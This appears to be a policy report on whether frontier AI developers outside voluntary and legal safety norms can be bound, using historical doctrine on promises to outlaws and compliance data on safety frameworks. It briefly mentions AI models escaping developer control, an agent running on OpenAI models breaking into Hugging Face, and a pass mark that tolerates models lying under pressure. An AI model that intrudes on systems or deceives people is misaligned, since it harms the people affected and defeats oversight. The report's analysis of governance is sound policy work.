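# Whether frontier AI developers outside agreed norms can be bound by commitments

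## Developers outside the norms, and what it means to bind one

A frontier developer is a company or group that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX) are the best-known American ones, and Zhipu is one of several in China. Training is a very large computation that produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an answer. Governments take a particular interest in these companies because their models could help someone make a biological weapon, could break into computer systems without human direction, or could escape their developer's control.

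Definitions of a frontier model differ. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which contains the safety pledges sixteen companies signed at the summit, covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), instead defines a frontier model as one whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Both texts are cited from AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents.

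A developer that trained a first-rate model with unusually little computing power would meet the Seoul definition but could stay under California's threshold. California's heaviest duties also apply only to a "large" frontier developer, meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They would not apply to a well-funded laboratory that sells almost nothing. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

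The norms themselves are written expectations about how such a company should test its models, guard them and report on them. Five instruments matter most:

- July 2023: seven American companies gave the Biden White House voluntary pledges on safety and security, which Ee and O’Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, found notable for explicitly targeting frontier models.
- May 2024: the sixteen companies at Seoul promised to publish policies on severe risks before the next summit, in France.
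- July 2025: the European Union published a voluntary code that helps developers show compliance with its AI Act, as the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains.
- September 2025: California enacted SB 53, which obliges large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it.
- September 2026: six companies signed a one-page White House accord on internal controls and outside audits, which Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described as formalised self-regulation.

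SB 53 is the only statute on the list, though *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reports that New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws. A statute can bind developers that never agreed to it, but the other four instruments cover only the companies that chose to join.

### Four ways to be outside

An outside developer is a frontier developer that has refused, only partly accepted, abandoned or evaded a given set of norms. In July 2025, for example, Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, announced that the company would not sign the EU code, and complained of "legal uncertainties for model developers" and of measures that went too far (Kroet, 2025). A year later Meta had still not signed (Soares, 2026).

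xAI signed in part. The code has three chapters, on transparency, on copyright, and on safety and security, and at the end of July 2025 xAI said it would sign the last of these, according to Reuters, in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It left the other two alone. For anyone worried about dangerous models this is a milder case than it sounds, since the chapter xAI accepted is the one written for the most advanced models. Partial acceptance can also run the other way, with a company taking the cheap parts of a code and leaving the part that would constrain it.

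A developer may also sign and then lapse. For example, a signatory of the Seoul pledges might publish its policy on time, including a promise to stop work on any model it cannot make safe, then delete that promise two years later when a rival pulls ahead. It is not obvious that this would count as a lapse, because the Seoul text allows signatories to change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change publicly. A company that deleted the promise without explanation would have broken its word, but one that published its reasons could argue that it had stayed within the pledge, even if little of the original promise remained.

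The last kind of developer hides, or works without a licence that the law requires. The main American instruments do not create licences, so the example here is hypothetical. SB 53 requires developers to publish documents and report incidents, but not to get permission to train. The executive order that President Trump issued on 2 June 2026 directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for dealing with developers before they release a model (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*). Suppose a country did require a licence for any training run above 10^26 operations, and a group there rented computers through three shell companies, split the run between them and told no one. The authorities can argue with Meta, whose refusal is on the record, but they would have to discover this group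 first.

### Inside one set of norms and outside another

Whether a developer is outside the norms depends on which norms are meant. According to press reports collected in *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the White House accord of September 2026 and circulated the draft, fourteen months after his company turned down the EU's code. Microsoft and Amazon signed the European code but not the accord, though Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the other executives agreed to it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the six companies that did sign. The table leaves out the sixth, Nvidia, because it is chiefly a chipmaker.

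| Developer | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | EU code | White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Signed | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Meta | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed |
| xAI | Not among the seven | Signed | One chapter | Signed |
| Zhipu | Not among the seven | Signed | Not on the list | Not among the six |

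A developer's absence from a list of signatories is weaker evidence than a refusal to sign. The EU code has no signing deadline, and Zhipu's absence from the Commission's list may mean that it objected, saw no advantage in signing, or had not got round to it. Signing every instrument does not make a developer safe, either. OpenAI had signed the first three instruments by July 2026, when an agent running on its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

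### Consent and jurisdiction

A commitment is an actor's stated promise to do or not do something. It depends on consent, so Meta could decline the European code and xAI could sign only one chapter of it. Signatories can also withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

Meta declined to sign the code, but it is still bound by the AI Act, the statute behind it. A developer that doesn't sign must still report its safety measures to the Commission's AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to investigate and fine developers. News coverage of who "joined" or "rejected" the European rules tends to obscure the fact that only the code is voluntary.

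Whether a law can apply to a company without its consent depends on jurisdiction, a state's legal power over a person or an act. A state can write rules for a foreign company that sells to its residents. Collecting a fine from that company is harder, and usually requires it to have something within the state's reach, such as an office, a bank account or customers it does not want to lose. The Seoul pledges give a special role to "home governments", the governments of the countries where the companies have their headquarters. This makes sense because a home government has the most to seize, but it is less reassuring if that government does not share the norms. The hardest company to reach is a non-signatory (a company that has not signed a code) with its headquarters in a non-party state (one that has not joined a treaty).

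### Three meanings of "binding"

People use the word "binding" loosely. Trump called the September accord "morally binding", although it is voluntary and sets no penalties. The European Commission wants a signature on its code to come from someone with the authority "to bind" the company, which may then leave whenever it likes. Three separate questions hide in the word:

1. Is there a legal duty, one that a court, tribunal or regulator would recognise? If so, the commitment is legally binding.
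2. Can anyone enforce it? A commitment is enforceable if somebody has both the power and a practical way to impose a remedy for breach.
3. Would the promisor keep it anyway? A promise is self-enforcing if the promisor keeps it without a court, because keeping it pays more than breaking it.

The answers can differ for the same promise. Suppose a developer called Tarn promises to spend thirty days testing each new model for dangerous biological knowledge before releasing it.

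Tarn first makes the promise in a blog post. Suppose the post creates no legal duty, though some posts do, and no outsider can punish Tarn. But most of Tarn's income comes from hospitals that would cancel their contracts if they learned it had skipped the tests, so it runs them. The promise therefore binds Tarn only in the third sense.

Now suppose Tarn writes the same words into a contract with a foreign government, and its customers are advertisers who do not care about biology. A court in that country would recognise the duty but could not enforce a judgment, because Tarn has no staff, money or sales there. With no other reason to keep the commitment, Tarn skips the tests when a rival launches a better model.

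If the contract were moved to Tarn's home country, a court there could make Tarn pay $20 million for a breach. But waiting thirty days while the rival's model is on sale would cost Tarn $200 million, so it would release its model at once and pay the damages. The promise would be legally binding and enforceable, but the damages would be too small to make Tarn keep it.

A commitment can also be enforced without a legal duty. If the company that rents Tarn its computers is free to cut it off, and has made clear that it will do so unless Tarn tests its models, that company has the power and the practical means to punish Tarn for breaking the promise in its blog post. Much of the pressure on outside developers may have to come from such suppliers and customers, since they can act without first winning a case.

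Tarn could make its promise more believable by offering security, meaning money, assets or permissions that a promisor loses if it breaks the promise. For example, it could deposit $300 million with a bank, to be forfeited in place of damages if it cuts the tests short. Breaking the promise would still save $200 million but would now cost $300 million, so Tarn would wait. The deposit only deters cheating if somebody would notice a breach. If Tarn could test for ten days, backdate the records and get away with it half the time, its expected loss would be $150 million, less than the $200 million it would save, so cheating would be profitable again.

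It is therefore important that outsiders can verify whether a commitment is being kept. How hard that is depends on the commitment. Anyone can check online whether a company has published a document, but checking whether the company followed it requires access inside the company. The White House accord provides for external auditors, and the companies agreed in December 2026 to hire them by the end of that month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

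### What developers usually promise

The document is generally a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. In the standard design, described in the Seoul pledges, the developer sets thresholds, which are levels of risk it would regard as intolerable, and says how it will measure whether a model is near one. It also lists the safeguards it would apply, and undertakes not to develop or release the model at all if no safeguard can bring the risk back below the threshold. SB 53 requires a similar document, called a "frontier AI framework". In both cases the developer writes its own thresholds, so two companies can each comply fully while tolerating quite different dangers.

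A developer cannot undo an open-weight release, in which it publishes a model's files for anyone to download and run. Meta has released some of its most advanced models this way, and Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the 2023 pledges left open how a company should decide on such a release. If a developer breaks a promise about a model that it runs on its own computers, a regulator can order it to switch the model off. Once thousands of people have copies of the weights, a regulator can still fine the developer but cannot recall the model, so a promise about open weights has to prevent the breach to be effective.

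### Why a single outside developer matters

When five of six developers keep to a norm, the sixth makes it harder for them to continue. If all six hold a new model back for thirty days of testing, none loses customers to the others, and the delay costs them little. If one releases on the first day, buyers who want the newest model can buy from it, and the other five lose sales by waiting. Their delay also prevents less harm, because the sixth developer's model may be dangerous and is already on the market.

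A conditional commitment, which takes effect only if others do something, is even more vulnerable to developers outside the norms. For example, a pledge to pause if all rivals pause does not take effect while even one rival continues.

These pressures were visible on the day of the White House accord. OpenAI had just halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a television interview that pacing its progress sometimes meant not training a model. Rugaber and colleagues reported that Trump, the same day, described AI as a race between the United States and China with no "second place". Anyone who believes that will find it hard to pause while a competitor continues. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center objected to the accord for roughly this reason, and called for legal liability, regulation and a change in the race dynamics themselves.

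How far an outside developer weakens other companies' restraint depends on how good its models are. One that is years behind will draw away few customers, and some buyers will pay for careful testing whatever the competition does. The pressure is greatest when the outside developer is close enough to overtake the others. A developer that is behind can still be dangerous, because a model does not have to be the best on the market to cause harm. SB 53 treats a single incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage, and one developer could cause such an incident alone.

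## Whether an agreement with an outlawed or unlicensed party is valid

If a single developer could cause a catastrophe, a government may decide that the quickest way to stop the developer is to offer it leniency in exchange for halting its work. The deal is worth little if either side can later argue that it was never valid because the developer was acting outside the law when it agreed.

Most outside developers can make valid agreements. Meta, for example, broke no law by declining to sign the EU's code, and it can sign a contract like any other company. Validity is less clear when a developer trains models without a licence the law requires. AI law offers little guidance on such cases, but philosophers and lawyers have argued for two thousand years about promises to pirates, brigands and rebels.

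### Pirates and brigands

The Roman statesman Cicero argued in *On Duties* (44 BC) that someone who promises pirates a ransom for his life and then keeps the money has deceived nobody, even if he swore an oath. He regarded a foreign state at war with Rome as a lawful enemy, but a pirate as the common enemy of everyone, to whom nobody owed good faith, even under oath. He did not count breaking such an oath as perjury, because to him perjury meant breaking an oath that the swearer had understood he ought to perform.

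Cicero's exception for pirates is narrow. He denied that the other side's bad faith cancels a promise, and warned that people who say it does may only be looking for an excuse to break their word. He thought fear released people from ordinary promises but not from oaths. He told with approval the story of Marcus Pomponius, a Roman official who dropped a prosecution because the defendant's son had made him swear to at swordpoint. So when Cicero excused breaking even a sworn promise to pay ransom, his reason was the pirates' status rather than the victim's fear.

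A rule based on status is a problem because somebody has to decide each party's status. If a government could cancel its promises by declaring the other side pirates, nobody at risk of that label would accept its promises, and the government would have to use force where a bargain might have worked. The Dutch jurist Grotius gives a good counterexample in *On Good Faith Between Enemies*, a chapter of his 1625 treatise on the law of war. The Roman general Pompey ended the war with the pirates largely by treaty, promising to spare their lives and give them somewhere to live without plundering.

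Grotius accepted that pirates lack the special legal standing of an enemy state. But they are human beings capable of reason, he argued, and anyone capable of reason can acquire a right from a promise. He also separated promising from truth-telling. War may loosen the duty to tell an enemy the truth, but a promise gives the other person a new right. On this view, a regulator that breaks a settlement with a developer acts very differently from an investigator who poses as a customer to find an illegal training run, because the settlement gave the developer a right.

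Grotius then raised a better objection than Cicero's, that if a state may punish a serious criminal by taking his life or property, it may also take away his rights under a promise. He answered that a state that negotiates with someone it knows to be a criminal must have meant to waive that punishment, because otherwise the negotiation would have had no point. He quoted Nabis, the ruler of Sparta. When a Roman general reproached him for being a tyrant, Nabis replied that he had been the same man when the Romans made their alliance with him.

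This seems right, but it protects the outlaw only against objections based on what the other side knew. A regulator that settles with a company over one illegal training run has not waived its objection to a second run that the company concealed. Grotius also said little about how such agreements affect third parties. If unlicensed developers get lenient terms, others may put off applying for a licence. The regulator therefore has reason to offer few deals, and to offer worse terms to developers that wait to be found. But this is a poor reason to break an existing deal, because by then the developer has given up whatever the regulator wanted.

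Grotius conceded nearly everything to Cicero on enforcement. He wrote that someone who breaks a promise to a brigand does wrong, but that other nations will not punish him because they hate brigands too much to care.

### Promises made from fear, and the Fool

An outlaw who bargains with a state is usually afraid of it, and sometimes the state is afraid too. Grotius held that a person who extorts a promise by unjust threats must release the promisor, but he made an exception for formal wars between states, where fear does not excuse breaking a promise. Losers generally sign peace treaties because they are afraid, and if that made the treaties void, wars could end only in total victory.

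The English philosopher Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that where there is no government, a man who promises a ransom to save his life must pay it, because he has received his life in exchange. Even under a government, he wrote, a man who promises money to a thief owes it "till the civil law discharge" him. Courts today do release people from promises made to robbers, so in a country with working courts, Hobbes's principle usually means that such a promise is not binding. His argument for keeping the promise still applies where no court has power over both sides, as between a government and a developer in a hostile country.

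Hobbes thought a promise was fragile when neither side had yet performed and nobody could compel them to. Any reasonable suspicion then makes the agreement void, because whoever goes first may be handing an advantage to the other. But the suspicion has to come from something new, since a reason that did not stop a person from promising cannot excuse him from performing. Hobbes used the same reasoning against people who refused to keep faith with habitual promise-breakers, arguing that a record bad enough to cancel an agreement should have prevented it. A regulator that makes a deal with a known cheat therefore needs new evidence of cheating before it can walk away.

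Hobbes also gave the classic reply to the Fool, his name for someone who sees no reason to keep a covenant when breaking it benefits him. The reply covers cases where the other side has already performed, or where some power can force performance. Hobbes argued first that a breach may still have been unwise even if it happens to turn out well. He also argued that nobody survives without allies, that allies will accept a known promise-breaker only by mistake, and that it is unreasonable to rely on other people's mistakes for one's safety.

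A frontier developer needs allies, including chip suppliers, landlords and staff. Some of them might abandon it if it openly broke a settlement with a regulator. This reason to keep the settlement is weaker if the breach would be secret or the allies wouldn't care.

The hardest case raised by the Fool in Hobbes's *Leviathan* is a breach so profitable that the winner no longer needs to fear anyone, such as the seizure of a kingdom. A developer might think the same way if it believed one more training run would put it beyond the reach of its rivals and regulator. Hobbes answered that nobody can reasonably expect such a gamble to succeed, and that a usurper who does succeed teaches others to copy him. The first point is an estimate of the odds, which a developer with a large enough lead could dispute.

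### Armed groups and the laws of war

The nearest modern equivalent of Cicero's pirates is an armed group fighting a government. Such groups cannot join the Geneva Conventions, which are treaties between states. Common Article 3, which appears in all four 1949 Conventions, nevertheless sets minimum standards of humane treatment for both sides in a civil war. It also urges them to adopt more of the Conventions through "special agreements", and provides that doing so does not change either side's legal status.

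That proviso addresses governments' frequent worry that signing anything with rebels will make them look legitimate. It separates the capacity to make a promise from the right to govern or to fight, which Cicero had conflated. A regulator could do the same by stating in a settlement that nothing in it amounts to a licence.

A special agreement can be valid and still fail. In May 1992 representatives of the three sides in Bosnia, brought together by the International Committee of the Red Cross, signed one covering the treatment of prisoners. That summer guards in detention camps there starved, beat and killed the people they held.

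If a government refuses to sign anything with a group, the group can still make a promise on its own. Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation, has written five standard promises for this purpose, called Deeds of Commitment. The first, from 2000, bans anti-personnel mines. Later ones cover children, sexual violence, health care and starvation.

Geneva Call's *What are the Deeds of Commitment?* describes a Deed as, in law, a unilateral declaration by an armed group. The group's political and military leaders sign it, Geneva Call countersigns as a witness, and the Canton of Geneva keeps the document without taking on any legal duty. The group must accept the text as written, usually after long discussions. Geneva Call lets a group sign only if its chain of command carries orders to every level and Geneva Call's staff can enter its territory freely.

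Both conditions would make sense for an AI developer. A promise to stop a training run means little if nobody in the company can order it stopped, or if no outsider can access the computers.

After signing the Deed, the group follows a plan with dates for measures such as training its fighters or issuing new orders. If Geneva Call hears of a violation, it investigates through several channels, raises the matter privately with the group's leaders and presses them to correct it. Its last resort, which it has never used, is to suspend talks, report the violations publicly and possibly repudiate the Deed. That may be because signatories behave well, or because Geneva Call would rather keep talking than lose its access.

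Geneva Call says that it approached more than 120 groups between 2000 and January 2019, and that more than 60 of them had signed at least one Deed by then. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records work with 186 groups and 15 new written commitments in 2025. Those 15 include declarations in other forms, so they cannot simply be added to the earlier total of Deeds.

The best evidence of compliance concerns mines, because people can count them. The Polisario Front, the independence movement in Western Sahara, destroyed the last 2,485 anti-personnel mines in its stockpile, bringing the total it had destroyed to 20,493. Evidence about conduct is weaker. In 2025 a member of an armed group in Myanmar reported that the group had stopped executing captured fighters, and BRN, a separatist group in southern Thailand, introduced stricter checks on the age of recruits.

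Geneva Call carried out nine comprehensive compliance reviews that year, which is few compared with 186 groups, and held eight confidential feedback sessions. Groups that sign and let inspectors in were probably more willing to restrain themselves to begin with, so it is hard to tell how much the Deeds changed. They do show that a group that cannot legally join a treaty can make a specific promise and let an outsider check some of it.

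### The Lomé amnesty

In July 1999 the government of Sierra Leone made peace with a rebel army, the Revolutionary United Front (RUF), in Lomé. It promised the rebels an "absolute and free" amnesty and agreed to take no legal action against them, according to Quimbee's *Prosecutor v. Kallon*, a case summary for law students. The RUF resumed fighting. The government then helped create an international tribunal whose founding documents ruled out amnesty for international crimes. When the tribunal's prosecutor charged Morris Kallon and Brima Bazzy Kamara, both men invoked the amnesty.

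The Special Court for Sierra Leone's *Summary of Decision on Preliminary Motion Based on Lack of Jurisdiction* (2004) records that the court rejected the defendants' challenge and held that the Lomé amnesty did not prevent it from trying international crimes from before July 1999. The main reason, given in a passage of the ruling in REDRESS's *Amnesties can not bar prosecution of international crimes*, was that any state may prosecute the gravest crimes wherever they took place (universal jurisdiction), and Sierra Leone could not give up a power that belonged to other states. The judges also held that the RUF had no capacity to make treaties, so the Lomé agreement created no obligations under international law, although it could still have effects within Sierra Leone.

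The court's reasoning would have applied even to rebels who kept the peace, so the result did not depend on the RUF's own breach. The Special Court for Sierra Leone later rejected the same defence from Allieu Kondewa, a leader of a militia that had fought on the government's side. Grotius, by contrast, would have released the government because of the RUF's breach, since he read the two sides' promises as conditions of each other.

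Amnesty International (2021) regretted that the Special Court had not expressly called the amnesty void under international law. The court's narrower ruling left open whether the amnesty still held in Sierra Leone's ordinary courts, which were separate from the Special Court. Sierra Leone's government appointed only a minority of the Special Court's judges and the UN secretary-general chose the others, as Meisenberg explained in the *International Review of the Red Cross*.

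The ruling does not apply directly to an unlicensed developer, which is unlikely to face charges of war crimes, but the limit on what the government could promise still applies. If a regulator in one country agrees not to punish a developer, a regulator in another country can still do so, and anyone with a private claim can still sue for damages. The developer should find out who else could take action against it and bring as many of them as possible into the agreement.

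### Illegality and duress in contract law

A registered company is a legal person, so it can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. It keeps those abilities even if it lacks a licence for one activity. A court hearing a contract dispute would therefore look mainly at what the contract requires and how each side came to sign it, and would spend little time on Cicero's question of what kind of party the company is.

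A contract to do forbidden work may be void, meaning it never had legal effect, or a court may refuse to enforce it. California is especially strict with builders. An unlicensed contractor there cannot sue for payment, however good the work, and the customer can sue to recover any money paid. English courts are more flexible. In *Patel v Mirza* (2016), the UK Supreme Court let a man recover £620,000 he had handed over for an illegal bet on inside information, because the bet never took place. English judges now ask whether refusing a claim would serve the purpose of the law the parties broke, and whether refusal would be disproportionate.

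Rules like these would matter to an unlicensed developer's suppliers. A company that knowingly rents out computers for an illegal training run may be unable to recover payment in court, so it has a reason to ask to see the developer's licence first.

Duress instead makes a contract voidable, which means that it stands until the victim cancels it. The victim must usually show an improper threat that left no reasonable alternative. A regulator's threat to impose a statutory fine is normally proper, even if the fine would ruin the company. But if an official threatens to have the founder arrested unless the company hands over some of its shares, the company can cancel the agreement. Grotius similarly accepted treaties signed from fear of defeat but rejected promises extorted from a captured ambassador.

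The threat can also come from the developer. Suppose it holds a dangerous model and says it will publish the weights unless the regulator promises not to prosecute. The regulator promises, the developer deletes the weights, and the regulator prosecutes anyway. Most courts would have little sympathy for the developer, and here Grotius would probably agree with them. But the next developer to make the same threat will not believe the regulator and may publish. A government that expects such emergencies might want a legal way to make promises under threat that it cannot later cancel, but having one would also make the threat more attractive, and there may be no good answer to this problem.

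### An unlicensed developer makes a deal

The hypothetical group from the previous section, here called Brack, rented computers through three shell companies in a country where large training runs need a licence. Its run will take 100 days and cost $2 million a day. On day 70, one of the computer suppliers notices the pattern and tells the regulator, which can fine Brack up to $50 million and refer its directors to prosecutors.

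The two sides sign an agreement. Brack will stop within two days, delete the partly trained model and let inspectors into its offices and computer systems for a year. In return the regulator will reduce the fine to $5 million and will not refer the directors.

The regulator hardly needs the agreement to make Brack stop training, because training without a licence is already illegal. This overlap slightly weakens the agreement as a contract. English and American law normally require each side to give something in exchange, and a promise merely to obey the law often does not count. Brack's promises to delete the model and admit inspectors are more likely to count, provided the licensing law did not already require those steps. To enforce them, the regulator would need a statutory power to make settlements, and it would be safer still if a judge turned the terms into a court order.

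Brack might argue that it signed under duress. The argument should fail, because the regulator threatened only what the statute allows. Even if it succeeded, Brack would again face the full fine instead of the reduced one.

Who signs the agreement could cause more trouble. If only one of the three shell companies signs, the other two have promised nothing and might carry on with the run. The regulator should therefore insist that all three companies sign, along with the people who control them.

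It may also want Brack's directors to describe everything the group has trained. Hobbes thought that a promise to accuse oneself is invalid without an assurance of pardon, and many legal systems similarly protect individuals. In the United States, a person can refuse to give self-incriminating testimony but a company cannot. An American regulator could therefore demand Brack's records, but the directors might say nothing until promised that nobody would use their answers against them.

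Brack's own rights under the agreement are weaker but still useful. Suppose Brack deletes the model after spending about $140 million on the run, and the regulator then demands the full $50 million fine. Brack could show a court the agreement and ask it to hold the fine at $5 million. It would have a good case if the official who signed had the authority to do so, but a poor one if it had concealed another run.

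The regulator's promise not to refer the directors for prosecution protects them less than it seems to. Even if the regulator keeps it, an independent prosecutor who reads about the case in a newspaper could still bring charges, so the directors would need the prosecutor to sign the agreement too.

Some terms would be unenforceable by either side. If the regulator had agreed to let Brack finish the last 30 days in return for a larger payment, a court would almost certainly refuse to enforce the agreement, because a regulator cannot sell exemptions the statute does not provide.

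### Where the comparison with armed groups fails

Most developers are easier to deal with than armed groups. A developer is normally registered in a country, keeps money in banks and has directors whose names are on public record. A court can serve papers on it, freeze its accounts and, in many countries, ban its directors from running companies. Geneva Call created the Deeds because armed groups could not sign the relevant treaties. A developer can sign an ordinary contract with a regulator, so an unenforceable declaration from a company with billions of dollars in assets is too little for a regulator to accept.

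The comparison with armed groups also makes developers' commitments look easier to verify than they are. Villagers can see whether fighters have stopped laying mines or whether children still carry guns, and can tell Geneva Call, but very few people can observe a training run.

The comparison with armed groups becomes more apt as a developer gives up its legal home. Brack's shell companies may own nothing except a rental agreement, and its founders may live in different countries. Armed groups can break up after making a commitment, and in South Sudan Geneva Call had to adjust its work because fighters kept defecting from one group to another. Brack's engineers could likewise leave with what they know and start again under a new name that no agreement covers. A regulator that settles with a group like this should get the engineers' own signatures, on promises that still bind them at their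 next employer.

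## How often developers have kept promises that nobody could enforce

Most promises that frontier developers have made to governments are weaker than the agreement Brack signed, because no court could order the companies to keep them and no inspector could enter their offices to check. By the end of 2024, companies could show that they had done about half of what they promised the White House in 2023. Most of the companies that promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework have done so, though some were late. Four leading developers have since weakened or withdrawn the most demanding promise, which was to stop work on a model they could not make safe.

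### The White House pledges of 2023

Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined the seven original signatories in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. All sixteen accepted essentially the same eight commitments. These included promises to attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), guard unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, and mark audio and images made by AI. The White House set up no way to monitor compliance.

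In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked for themselves whether companies had kept their commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. The commitment to guard model weights, for example, became three questions: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it.

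A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

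Scores also varied widely between commitments. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-made media, but many got those points automatically because they make no audio or image models. The eight that do make them averaged 84%. Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, with an average of 17% and eleven companies at zero. Wang and colleagues give 17% in their abstract but 23% in their results, because Palantir is scored zero in one and full marks in the other.

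Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September. The gap may not mean that early signatories were more sincere, since Inflection also signed in July and scored only 37%, equal to the lowest score in the September group. The other six July signatories were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes guidance on safety practices. Wang and colleagues suspected that the pledges were a better fit for the early signatories' ordinary business, which seems right. Some of the sixteen companies hardly develop models, so they had few model weights to protect.

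The scores measure what companies disclosed, so an average of 53% doesn't mean that they broke 47% of their promises. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company that scored zero on security may have excellent security but keep the details secret to guard against theft. The scores can also overstate how well a company behaved. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

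The study also can't show what the companies would have done without the pledges. All sixteen reported what their models can do, but a company with a product to sell would do that anyway. To measure the effect of signing, Wang and colleagues would have had to score the same companies before July 2023, as well as similar companies that never signed, and they did neither. They recommended that, within about six months of making a pledge, companies report what they have done to carry it out, partly to show whether they changed anything.

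### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul pledges are easier to check because each company had to publish its safety framework by a set date, which ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives as 10 February 2025. Magic, Nvidia and the Chinese developers 01.AI and Minimax later joined the original sixteen companies.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tracks which companies have published safety frameworks. In early 2025, its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed finished frameworks from nine of the original sixteen companies and a draft from xAI. Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute, in the United Arab Emirates, had published no framework. IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counted neither as a framework for severe risks.

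The promise required more than publishing a document, and a stricter assessment rated companies lower. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' promises, reported that most signatories had not met every component. It said those falling short included Meta, which had published a framework, and Mistral, which had not, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

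xAI shows how hard it can be to decide whether a company has kept its word. On the day of the deadline it posted a draft and said that a revised version would follow within three months. That date passed in May without one. The finished framework came out on 20 August 2025, more than six months after the Seoul deadline and three months after the date xAI had set for itself.

Depending on how strictly one reads its Seoul pledge, xAI either broke it twice or fulfilled it late. No government had the power to fine xAI for the delay. By the time it published its safety framework, it had also said it would sign the safety chapter of the EU's code, which calls for one too, so the Seoul pledge may not have been why it published.

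The finished framework is also unusual because it sets numerical limits. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), xAI would release a model only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI also required a dishonesty rate below one in two on a test of whether models lie under pressure, so a model that lied 49% of the time would pass. An outsider could check whether a model met these limits, which most frameworks don't allow.

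By December 2025, METR counted published frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories, now including xAI and Nvidia. Ten of the twelve were among the original sixteen signatories. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) likewise found that eight of the twenty had failed to honour the commitment, including all three Chinese signatories. At least two of those eight, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had no framework in June 2026, more than a year after the deadline.

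The deadline probably had some effect. More than half of the twelve frameworks appeared in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and several large companies, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, published theirs shortly before the French summit. So many companies would be unlikely to finish at the same time without a deadline. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before Seoul, so they had already done what they pledged to do.

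Having a framework is also weak evidence of how a company will act. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed all twelve against 65 criteria, drawing on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave them low scores and found many of the commitments too vague for anyone to predict a company's decisions or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. Such vague promises are hard to break, so counting broken promises will tend to make the companies that wrote the vaguest ones look more reliable than they are.

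### Signatories and non-signatories in 2026

The broadest recent comparison of developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it into 37 indicators across six areas. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and a C is worth 2.0.

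| Developer | Overall grade | Score | Grade for safety framework | Signed at Seoul | Has a framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D- | 0.88 | D- | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | No | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | Yes | Yes |
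| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | Yes | No |

OpenAI's score is just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, though the institute gives it a C+ elsewhere in the document. xAI fell from fourth place in the previous edition to seventh and, for the first time since the index began, did not return the institute's survey. Reviewers complained that xAI's framework does not name anyone with authority to decide and has no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about release.

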